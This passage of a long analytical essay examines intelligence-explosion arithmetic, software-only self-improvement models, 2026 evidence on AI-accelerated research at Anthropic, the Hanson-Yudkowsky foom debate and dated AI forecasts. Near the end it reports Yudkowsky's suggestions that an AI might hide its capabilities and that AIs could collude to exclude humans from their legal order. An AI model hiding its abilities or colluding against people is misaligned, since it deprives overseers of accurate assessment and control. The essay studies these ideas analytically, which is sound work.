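Computing power would therefore become infinite four years after machines matched human researchers. Yudkowsky added that this growth would outpace any increase in a task's difficulty, even if no one got smarter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits the same series to Solomonoff, who published it in 1985.

Hanson (1996) replied the next day, in two lines, that computing power isn't smartness and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument to show that it doubles every two subjective years.

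Yudkowsky later gave up most of the claim. In an email, Yudkowsky (1998) said the series illustrated positive feedback but was not a plausible scenario. He wrote that nobody had justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He still thought the series was, if anything, too slow, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence rather than speed.

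### When each doubling is harder than the last

The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Suppose instead that each one takes *g* times as much as the one before. The researchers still think twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes g/2 times as long as the last, and the total is:

2 + 2(g/2) + 2(g/2)² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − g/2) years

Here g is the factor by which the work needed for a hardware doubling grows each time. Yudkowsky's case is g = 1, where the doubling times add up to a limit of four years. The limit is eight years if g is 1.5 and forty if g is 1.9. At g = 2 the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, so hardware keeps doubling every two years. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last, as Hanson feared.

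The history of chips gives an estimate of g. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Those 43 years contain about 21.5 doublings, so g is roughly 18^(1/21.5), or 1.14. With that value, the limit comes after about 4.7 years instead of four.

The 18-fold increase in research effort barely weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because the researchers in his series double in speed each round while the work grows by only 14%. The increase is a problem for companies that have to hire human engineers, and people often cite it as a sign that good ideas for improving technology are running out.

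The estimate understates how long each doubling would take, for two reasons. Bloom and his colleagues measured research effort by spending, which pays for laboratories and test equipment as well as thinking, and faster thinkers would still have to wait for the equipment. Computing gains since 2004 have also come mostly from parallel processing, so better hardware would make it easier to run more AI researchers than to run faster ones. If twice as many researchers get only √2 times as much done, each doubling takes √(1.14/2), or about 0.76, times as long as the one before, and the series reaches its limit after about eight years.

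### Factories remove the limit

Making the chips also takes time. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Even in a finished factory, an advanced chip takes about three months to make.

Suppose that each two-year doubling takes one year of research and one year of building and equipping factories, and that faster thinking shortens only the research. The research time still shrinks towards zero, but every doubling now takes at least a year. The table gives the total time in years.

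| Assumption | 1 doubling | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Yudkowsky's series (g = 1) | 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Moore's law estimate (g = 1.14) | 2 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Harder research (g = 1.5) | 2 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| g = 1.14, with a year of building per doubling | 2 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 22.3 |

With the building delay, hardware eventually doubles about once a year, twice as fast as before. That would matter a great deal, but computing power never becomes infinite.

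*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves this in general. If each trip round the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. For the total time of endless trips to be finite, the time per trip must shrink towards zero fast enough. If successive trips take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time still grows without limit. Moravec had found much the same condition by 2003. In his version, the total time is finite if the machines' speed grows with the square of the number of generations, but not if it grows only in proportion to that number.

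Growth can be extremely fast even with a fixed delay. If computing power squared itself every year, it would go from 2 to 65,536 in four years. Chip making has never worked like this, since each generation has typically doubled the number of transistors.

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to avoid the delay, relying on the engineer Eric Drexler's claim that such fast hardware was possible. He thought the singularity would follow superhuman AI by between an hour and a year. Nobody has yet built Drexler's molecular factories, so Yudkowsky's estimate depends on a second unproven technology, a dependence that the arithmetic of the series doesn't show.

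### What AI has done for chips

AI already designs parts of the chips it runs on. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a neural network could lay out the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google used the method, later named AlphaChip, for several generations of its AI processors. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, and other specialists disputed that it beat existing tools. Google replied that the critics had skipped an important part of the network's training.

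Other results are less controversial. Nvidia reported in 2022 that a program trained by trial and error had designed adding circuits that were up to 25% smaller than those from standard software and just as fast. Nvidia's Hopper chips contain nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has language models propose changes to code, then tests the changes automatically. In 2025, it found unnecessary bits to remove from a multiplication circuit, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming processor. AlphaEvolve also cut the training time of Gemini, one of the language models it uses, by 1%.

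This is a small-scale version of Good's loop, because a model trained on Google's chips helped improve both the chips and its own training. But these tools speed up design, not factory construction. Shrinking transistors further also requires new materials and machines. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which manufacturers adopted in 2019, took more than twenty years to develop.

So far AI has increased the supply of computing mostly by attracting money. This is a kind of feedback loop, but it depends on investors and construction and can't accelerate without limit.

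Yudkowsky's four-year limit fails because it leaves out manufacturing time, a flaw we can identify even without human-level AI researchers to test the prediction. The weaker claim that such researchers would make hardware improve faster has not yet been tested, but the Moore's law data suggest that it is right, provided factories can keep up.

### Improving the software alone

An AI that improves its own program doesn't need a factory to make new chips, since a new training method can run on existing ones the same day. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this case in a 2025 report for Forethought, assuming that an AI could do every task in AI research and that the hardware stayed fixed.

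In their simplest model, AI researchers write papers. At first the hardware can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AIs. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, the third takes less than five weeks, and the limit arrives after eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. This is Yudkowsky's series with months in place of years and g equal to 1.5 or 3.

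Eth and Davidson express the same idea with *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles, so *r* = 1 ÷ log₂ g. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They took most of their estimates of *r* from Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with the number of researchers in each field. The right-hand column follows from *r*.

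| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 times |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 | 0.77 times |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | 0.61 times |

Image recognition is the closest of these to current AI. Its estimated r ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so self-improvement could either fade out or keep accelerating. Preliminary work by Epoch AI suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

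The value of r matters a great deal once AI does all the research. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the total time, including the first month, never exceeds 81 days however many doublings follow. If r is 0.7, the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days. Even with this slowdown, AI software would become about thirty times as efficient in a little under a year.

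Using the record this way credits all the progress to the growing number of researchers, but the computing power they used for experiments was growing too. Leaving out that computing power makes r look higher than it would be if the hardware stopped growing.

### Whether experiments hold the loop back

AI researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. Some of the best ideas, such as the transformer, show most of their value only on large computers. A million automated researchers sharing today's chips might therefore spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

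Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden tried to allow for this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagined replacing each human researcher with thirty equally able AIs that think thirty times as fast, which multiplies the supply of thought by 900. They kept the computing power for experiments fixed. In their model, research output depends on the product of thought and computing power, each raised to some power.

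The choice of formula matters more than any number in it. With equal weights on thought and computing, research output is the square root of their product, so 900 times as much thought with the same computing gives 30 times as much output. If thought and computing are harder to substitute for each other, their harmonic mean might be a better formula. The same increase in thought would then multiply output by 2 ÷ (1/900 + 1), or just under 2.

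Some evidence favours the optimistic formula. *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario published in 2025, drew on interviews with AI researchers who thought that having a tenth of their computing power would slow them down by about 40%. The square-root formula predicts a 68% slowdown and the harmonic mean 82%, so the researchers' estimate makes computing less important than either formula does. But they were guessing about a shortage they had not experienced, and its effects may differ from those of a surplus of thought. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion could improve algorithms by more than a factor of ten.

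Davidson and Houlden estimated that software progress would initially speed up by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Their median for r, adjusted for the limits on experiments, is 1.2. They assumed that software can improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 before reaching a ceiling. They gave a probability of about 60% that software improvements would then produce more than three years of ordinary AI progress in under a year, and about 20% that they would produce more than ten years' worth. They called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warned against trusting its exact numbers. The model also assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe.

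Training time constrains software progress as factories constrain hardware progress. A large model takes months to train, and if that time can't fall below some minimum, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* implies that software has no finite limit date either. However, some improvements, such as better tools around an existing model, need no new training run. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which the AIs use part of their gains to speed up training, and their main conclusions held.

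David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters haven't supplied the evidence it requires. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, some essential step to become a bottleneck, and physical resources to run short. He also argues that intelligence has grown far more slowly than the hardware behind it.

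He is right that ideas get harder to find, but acceleration stops only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last, and chip research got harder much more slowly than that. His point about slow growth has the same weakness as Sandberg's, which is that it depends on the scale used to measure growth. A chess rating, for example, is the logarithm of a player's strength, so steadily rising ratings mean exponentially growing strength. The bottleneck objection is much harder to answer, because a single slow step is enough to limit the whole process, and we can't tell from the record of human research where that step would be.

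### The speed-up of 2026

AI progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models. A new method can evidently speed up progress by itself. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses a later jump, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, and quotes the company as attributing the gains it could identify to "human research, not AI assistance".

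By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calculated from this that researchers were getting more than twice as much done, if the code was as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

The most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Almost all of that earlier period came after the acceleration that Epoch AI found, so METR was comparing against a pace that was already fast.

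Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based its estimate on eleven weeks at the company, interviews with about fifteen employees and internal data. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

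METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Software progress therefore seems able to accelerate without a matching acceleration in hardware, even before AI reaches human level. This bears on Sandberg's prediction that, if human-level AI arrived early, an explosion could grow only about as fast as the supply of hardware.

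Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work. The models did poorly on Epoch AI's own office tasks, which is a reason to take that caveat seriously.

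### How much help it takes to double progress

Yudkowsky assumed that researchers who think ten times as fast make progress ten times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the gain in progress is much smaller. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

AI capabilities depend on both training computation and algorithms. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must become perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if these matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra's best guess is that Anthropic's researchers need to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress.

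Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about five, or about eight under a rival model. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with this, but such reports can mislead. In an early 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are much better, so they surely do speed programmers up, but people may still misjudge by how much.

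If Cotra is right, a great deal of AI help has so far produced a modest increase in pace. This is the more detailed argument that Hanson asked for in 1996, and it partly vindicates him. It doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because AI help could keep growing faster than the research gets harder.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

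In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

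On 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which the company says it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the declaration to investors is partly a forecast, so it should not be counted as a second measurement alongside METR's.

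The speed-up surprised even people who expected one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold AI-driven acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that level by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

### A faster pace or an explosion

In an intelligence explosion, the improvements that AI finds would have to keep raising the pace of research by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of the work. A single doubling would not qualify, and a very good tool could double researchers' productivity without raising it any further, as Hanson's economic objection to fast minds implied.

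Good was right that machines could help design better machines, and they now do so to a useful extent. The intelligence explosion he predicted is still untested, because he was describing machines that outdo people at all intellectual work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

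Rising budgets will make it hard to tell whether AI is speeding up its own improvement. Eth and Davidson's r describes what happens when software improves on fixed hardware, but Anthropic's spending on computing is growing several-fold a year. If progress keeps accelerating, the extra chips may be part of the cause. The clearest sign of a software explosion would be progress that kept accelerating at a company whose staff and computing power had stopped growing, and no leading developer is in that position.

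The condition Good set may soon be met. After reading METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

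## Sudden takeoff in one place or gradual takeoff everywhere

If AI is helping Anthropic to improve its models twice as fast as before, its rivals may or may not be able to keep up. Whether they can is a separate question from how fast takeoff happens, though early forecasters often confused the two. AI could pass human level within a month in hundreds of laboratories at once, or one company could pull ahead of the world over twenty years.

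Vinge's 1993 talk described a fast takeoff that might also be widespread. He thought the human era might end within a month or two of an unexpected breakthrough, or even within a day or two. He added that if computer networks had spread widely enough, it might seem as if all our machines had woken up together. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later discussed local and distributed explosions as separate possibilities.

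### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about how fast AI would take off and whether it would happen in one place or everywhere. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which he called "foom". He meant that a single system would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. Hanson put the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

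Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights, perhaps about ten, separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, so a small team might find them all. He also expected that AI projects could share little of use with each other. He argued that even two AIs running the same code would each form their own concept of an apple, and their thoughts about it would be "written in a different language". AIs with different designs would find it even harder to share what they had learned, and an AI that improved its own code could not easily sell the improvement to one built differently. He therefore expected the gains to stay within the project that made them and compound there. He thought self-improvement would either fizzle out or explode, since smooth growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

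Hanson's main counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a head start in self-improving tools could ever let one group take over the world, it would have been Engelbart's team. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

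He also argued from economic history, where he counted only three sudden and lasting accelerations in growth, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, the gains spread more evenly than before, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. He expected AI designs to converge on common standards, as cars had after early oddities like the steam car. He also expected growth to speed up across the whole economy together.

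Hanson calculated that Yudkowsky's AI would have to grow in ability by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, doubling every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky replied that people would spend years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which it would need two to six orders of magnitude, or 7 to 20 doublings, to reach advanced nanotechnology. He added that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret that long.

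Three past transitions are a small sample, and it isn't obvious what they imply about a fourth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that Hanson never states the rule he uses to get from the trend to the forecast. To predict what a 100-megaton bomb would do to New York, we would reason from what such bombs do, and a table of past growth rates would be little help. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Yudkowsky, because his main precedents were the origin of life and the evolution of human brains.

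Even a takeoff shared among many AIs might leave people out. Yudkowsky feared that a population of AIs trading improvements with one another could easily agree to exclude humans from their legal system. Hanson expected AIs to respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep peace among themselves.

### How the side-claims turned out

It is too early to judge either man's main prediction, but both also made many smaller ones. In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn went through the 700-page book and scored the predictions that had strong evidence for or against them by then. Using a single document made it harder to pick only the good or bad predictions. For each one, 1a3orn asked which man's view made the actual outcome more surprising.

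| Claim, in Yudkowsky's favour | Verdict in the review |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky right |
| AI will come before brain emulation | Yudkowsky ahead, but both had been very unsure |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson right |
| Improvements in one project will not help others much | Hanson right |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson right |
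| Human knowledge matters little, given the right design | Unclear |
| A few big insights will be enough | Unclear, leaning towards Hanson |

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, but 1a3orn skimmed parts of the book and may have missed some predictions.

Hanson's clearest mistake was favoring Cyc, the database of hand-typed facts. Yudkowsky proposed a test for such systems: replace every English word in the database with a random symbol and see what the program can still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, but Cyc could do almost nothing. Language models also start with arbitrary symbols, because they receive each word fragment as a number, but they learn from examples how to use it. Hanson liked Cyc because he thought a mind needs a vast stock of inherited human knowledge. That idea has held up better than Cyc, since language models do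 depend on such a stock.

Yudkowsky had a good counterexample in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human Go players in 2017 without studying any human games. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow tools to manage without such knowledge. Language models have since combined the two approaches, learning first from human text and then from practice.

The verdict on exchange drew the most objections. 1a3orn's evidence was that engineers routinely reuse parts of one network in another, attach language models to vision models, and merge two networks by averaging their parameters. One reader would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because averaging seemed to work only for certain image generators. Another cited papers showing that averaging also works for language models, but only if the networks share a starting point and their early training, which rules out models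 that rival companies trained separately. A third observed that developers mostly train each new model from scratch and throw the old one away, as Yudkowsky's view would predict.

These readers were largely right about the insides of networks, since nobody can take a skill out of one company's model and put it into another's. But a model can learn a great deal from ordinary text that another model generated. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a small model from Meta on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The result cost less than $600 and followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its reasoning model R1, to teach reasoning to models that Meta and Alibaba had built.

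Yudkowsky had allowed that projects might share raw data and redo the learning themselves. But a stronger model's answers are much more than raw data, because they already contain the results of its learning. His argument about exchange failed because the barrier he described, though real, didn't isolate projects from one another.

Improvements in design spread even more easily. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. One reader suspected the review had misread Yudkowsky here, with some reason. He was writing about an AI that rewrites its own mind, whereas people found the transformer and described it in a paper for others. An AI could keep its discoveries to itself, or make changes that are useful only to it. So far, though, AI systems have mostly found improvements to ordinary code and chip designs, which any competent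 engineer could reuse.

A later reader of the review concluded that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, it may have been no better than astrology. Although that seems too harsh for the predictions about Cyc, it seems about right for the one about "a few big insights", since there is no agreed way to count insights.

### Christiano's version of gradual takeoff

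Hanson expected brain emulations to come first, which made his position less relevant as machine learning advanced. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, restated the gradual view without assuming emulations. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, covers his later argument with Yudkowsky.

Christiano made a testable prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows roughly 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. His prediction therefore allows extremely rapid change, provided that several years of slower but still very fast growth come first. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

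He reasoned that a slightly worse version of any useful invention usually comes earlier and is already worth having. In particular, he expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to nuclear reactors, where each neutron causes some average number of new ones and a tiny change in that number can matter enormously. If it is 0.999, a burst of neutrons shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, the burst grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky therefore thought the "mediocre" stage might last only a month, or even an hour.

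AI self-improvement differs from a nuclear chain reaction in two ways that weaken the comparison. An improvement to a program stays in place, while neutrons are lost and must be replaced for the reaction to continue. AI can also do a growing share of research while people do the rest, so there may be no sharp threshold between a process that dies out and one that takes off. The evidence so far supports Christiano's view that takeoff will be gradual. Programmers have used language models to write code, including code for AI research, since 2021, and five years later the most important parts of that research still depend on people.

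Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was human evolution. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so easy gains went unused until our ancestors stumbled on them. He argued that AI companies are less likely to miss such gains because they are always looking for useful abilities.

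That is a good reason to expect fewer jumps, but not to expect none. Progress can be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. The essay imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 would merit a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 would transform society, even though the rate is the same. Something similar happened on a small scale when Claude Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many freelance projects as its predecessor.

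The two men struggled to find anything to bet on, because both expected steady progress until shortly before the end. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard, though neither solved the hardest problem. Yudkowsky won, but on this evidence alone, someone who had considered the two equally reliable should now favour him by only about two to one. The result shows that mathematical ability arrived sooner than Christiano expected, and that is only loosely related to what happens after AI reaches human level.

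### Who can keep up in 2026

During the 2008 debate, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in a field is ahead of the rest. Shared standards and leaks of information narrow the gap. It widens when resources are unequal, when legal barriers prevent sharing, and when early wins make later ones easier. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added a few conditions of his own. AI in 2026 has strong examples of both the conditions that narrow the gap and those that widen it.

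Growth is more likely to be shared when companies use similar designs, because a method that works for one will probably work for the others. A company can delay this by keeping its method secret, but only for a limited time. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, along with its parameters and an account of how it was trained.

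Such open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also spread the gains. The best of them are Chinese and lag the leading American models by some months. The gap has narrowed partly because developers train on their rivals' outputs, a practice called distillation. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. According to Reuters, one American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

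Distillation helps followers more than it threatens leaders, because nobody can copy a model before it exists. It also requires access to the model, so if a company stops selling its best model, its rivals lose their source of examples.

The cost of computing favours whoever is ahead. The small team in a basement that Yudkowsky imagined could not pay for a frontier model. A successful model brings in revenue and investment for the next one, the kind of cumulative advantage Hanson had in mind. Export controls add a legal barrier. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

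However, high costs also make the leaders depend on Nvidia or Google for chips, on TSMC to manufacture them, and on outside investors to pay for them. Google has invested in Anthropic and supplied it with chips while competing with it. Hanson had expected such dependence to spread a winner's gains to its suppliers. A secret two-year project is also harder to imagine, because somebody would notice how much electricity it used.

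The clearest evidence for a leader is the models that companies keep to themselves. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Comparisons of public models therefore understate how far behind the followers are. Anthropic also redacted parts of METR's assessment in a deliberate attempt to stop the leaks Hanson was counting on. But at least two companies have such models, so there is not yet a single leading project of the kind Yudkowsky described.

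METR's estimates of the speed-up, 1.9-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for all developers, are a faint sign that the leader is pulling away. If both rates lasted a year, Anthropic would gain about six months of progress on the field as a whole, measured at the old pace. METR's figures are uncertain enough that the true difference could be close to zero.

### Why the approach does not settle the rest

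A lag of a few months leaves a rival further behind when AI improves faster. If a rival always reaches the leader's present level six months later, it is six months of progress behind at the pace AI has improved so far. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the same delay leaves it behind by what would have been five years of progress at the old pace. If the leader goes from human level to far beyond it in three weeks, the rival is still below human level when the takeoff ends. Rivals might shorten the delay by using AI in their own research, but their AI would be weaker than the leader's if the leader kept its best models private.

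The amount of sharing seen so far is therefore weak evidence about how widely a fast takeoff would be shared. It would be strong evidence if takeoff were slow, because copying, hiring and publishing would have time to close gaps, as they do now. Speed and sharing are separate issues, but how widely a takeoff is shared depends partly on how fast it is.

Gradual progress can also be fast. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that the current AI boom looked no different from earlier ones. He thought that human-level AI was probably more than five years away if progress isn't especially lumpy. Progress since then has come in many steps, much as he would expect, but they have been large and frequent, and this boom has gone far beyond the earlier ones.

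In December 2008, Yudkowsky described a path on which programmers with only partial insight use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, while the AI does little to improve itself. He considered this possible but unlikely, and said it would count against him "to some degree" if it happened. Developers have followed roughly this path so far.

Yudkowsky was more accurate about generality. He doubted that the economy would fill with specialised AIs that could match a person only as a group, and argued that a machine able to do biology research could learn many other jobs. The leading systems of 2026 are general models that write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. Yudkowsky attributed the prediction of a specialised economy to Hanson but warned that he might be misrepresenting him, so this outcome supports Yudkowsky more clearly than it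 counts against Hanson.

The larger predictions on both sides are not yet tested. World output is still growing at about 3% a year, so neither Christiano's four-year doubling nor Hanson's faster economy has begun. Even when AI is good enough to cause such growth, the statistics may not show it promptly. Yudkowsky pointed out that regulators can delay useful products for years, and that an AI might hide its capabilities if it benefited from doing so.

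Yudkowsky's prediction of a steep rise beyond human level is just as open. He did not expect an AI to pass the level of a very smart person, become mildly superhuman and then keep improving smoothly under its programmers' guidance. If several companies have systems like that for a few years and none pulls far ahead of the others, he will have been wrong by his own test.

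## The dated forecasts and what they teach about calibration

People remember forecasts of human-level AI mainly for their dates. The dates are also the hardest part to grade, because forecasters defined human-level AI differently, most gave no probability, and many of the deadlines are still years away.

### What each forecaster predicted

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. In 1993 Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had joked that AI enthusiasts had been making that claim for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Besides AI, his forecast covered a computer network that "woke up" and people made superhumanly intelligent by computer links or biological enhancements.

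People still argue about what Moravec predicted in 1988. In 2021, Yudkowsky attacked forecasts based on biology and portrayed Moravec as expecting human-level AI in about 2010. Readers who went back to *Mind Children* replied that 2010 was the date for a $10 million supercomputer with the brain's computing power, and that Moravec expected the same power in a personal computer by 2030. They disagreed about a passage on "human equivalence" in forty years, which one reader took to mean intelligent machines and another took to mean hardware alone. The book is clearer about the robot Moravec expected to work beside people in half a century, which would reason far better than a person and see and move about as well as one. His date for AI was therefore about 2038, and Yudkowsky confused it with the date for the supercomputer.

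In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that this would happen, with the winnings going to charity. Their rules require two-hour interviews, so the five-minute chats in which GPT-4.5 passed as human don't settle the bet. Kurzweil also predicted that the singularity would come in 2045, with the machine intelligence created that year a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

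In 1998 Bostrom outlined a case for superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century, and many readers took it as a forecast. In 2008 he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was more explicit in 2011, when he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, barring war or other disaster.

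Sceptics seldom gave dates. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls telling Yudkowsky in 2009 that human-level AI might plausibly be thousands of years away.

| Forecaster | Event and date | Stated confidence | Standing in December 2026 |
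|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | More probable than not | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots that match or surpass people by about 2038 | None | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Would be surprised otherwise | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | None | Missed; he had withdrawn it |
| Moravec, 1998 | Machines match the hardest human skills by about 2048 | None | Open |
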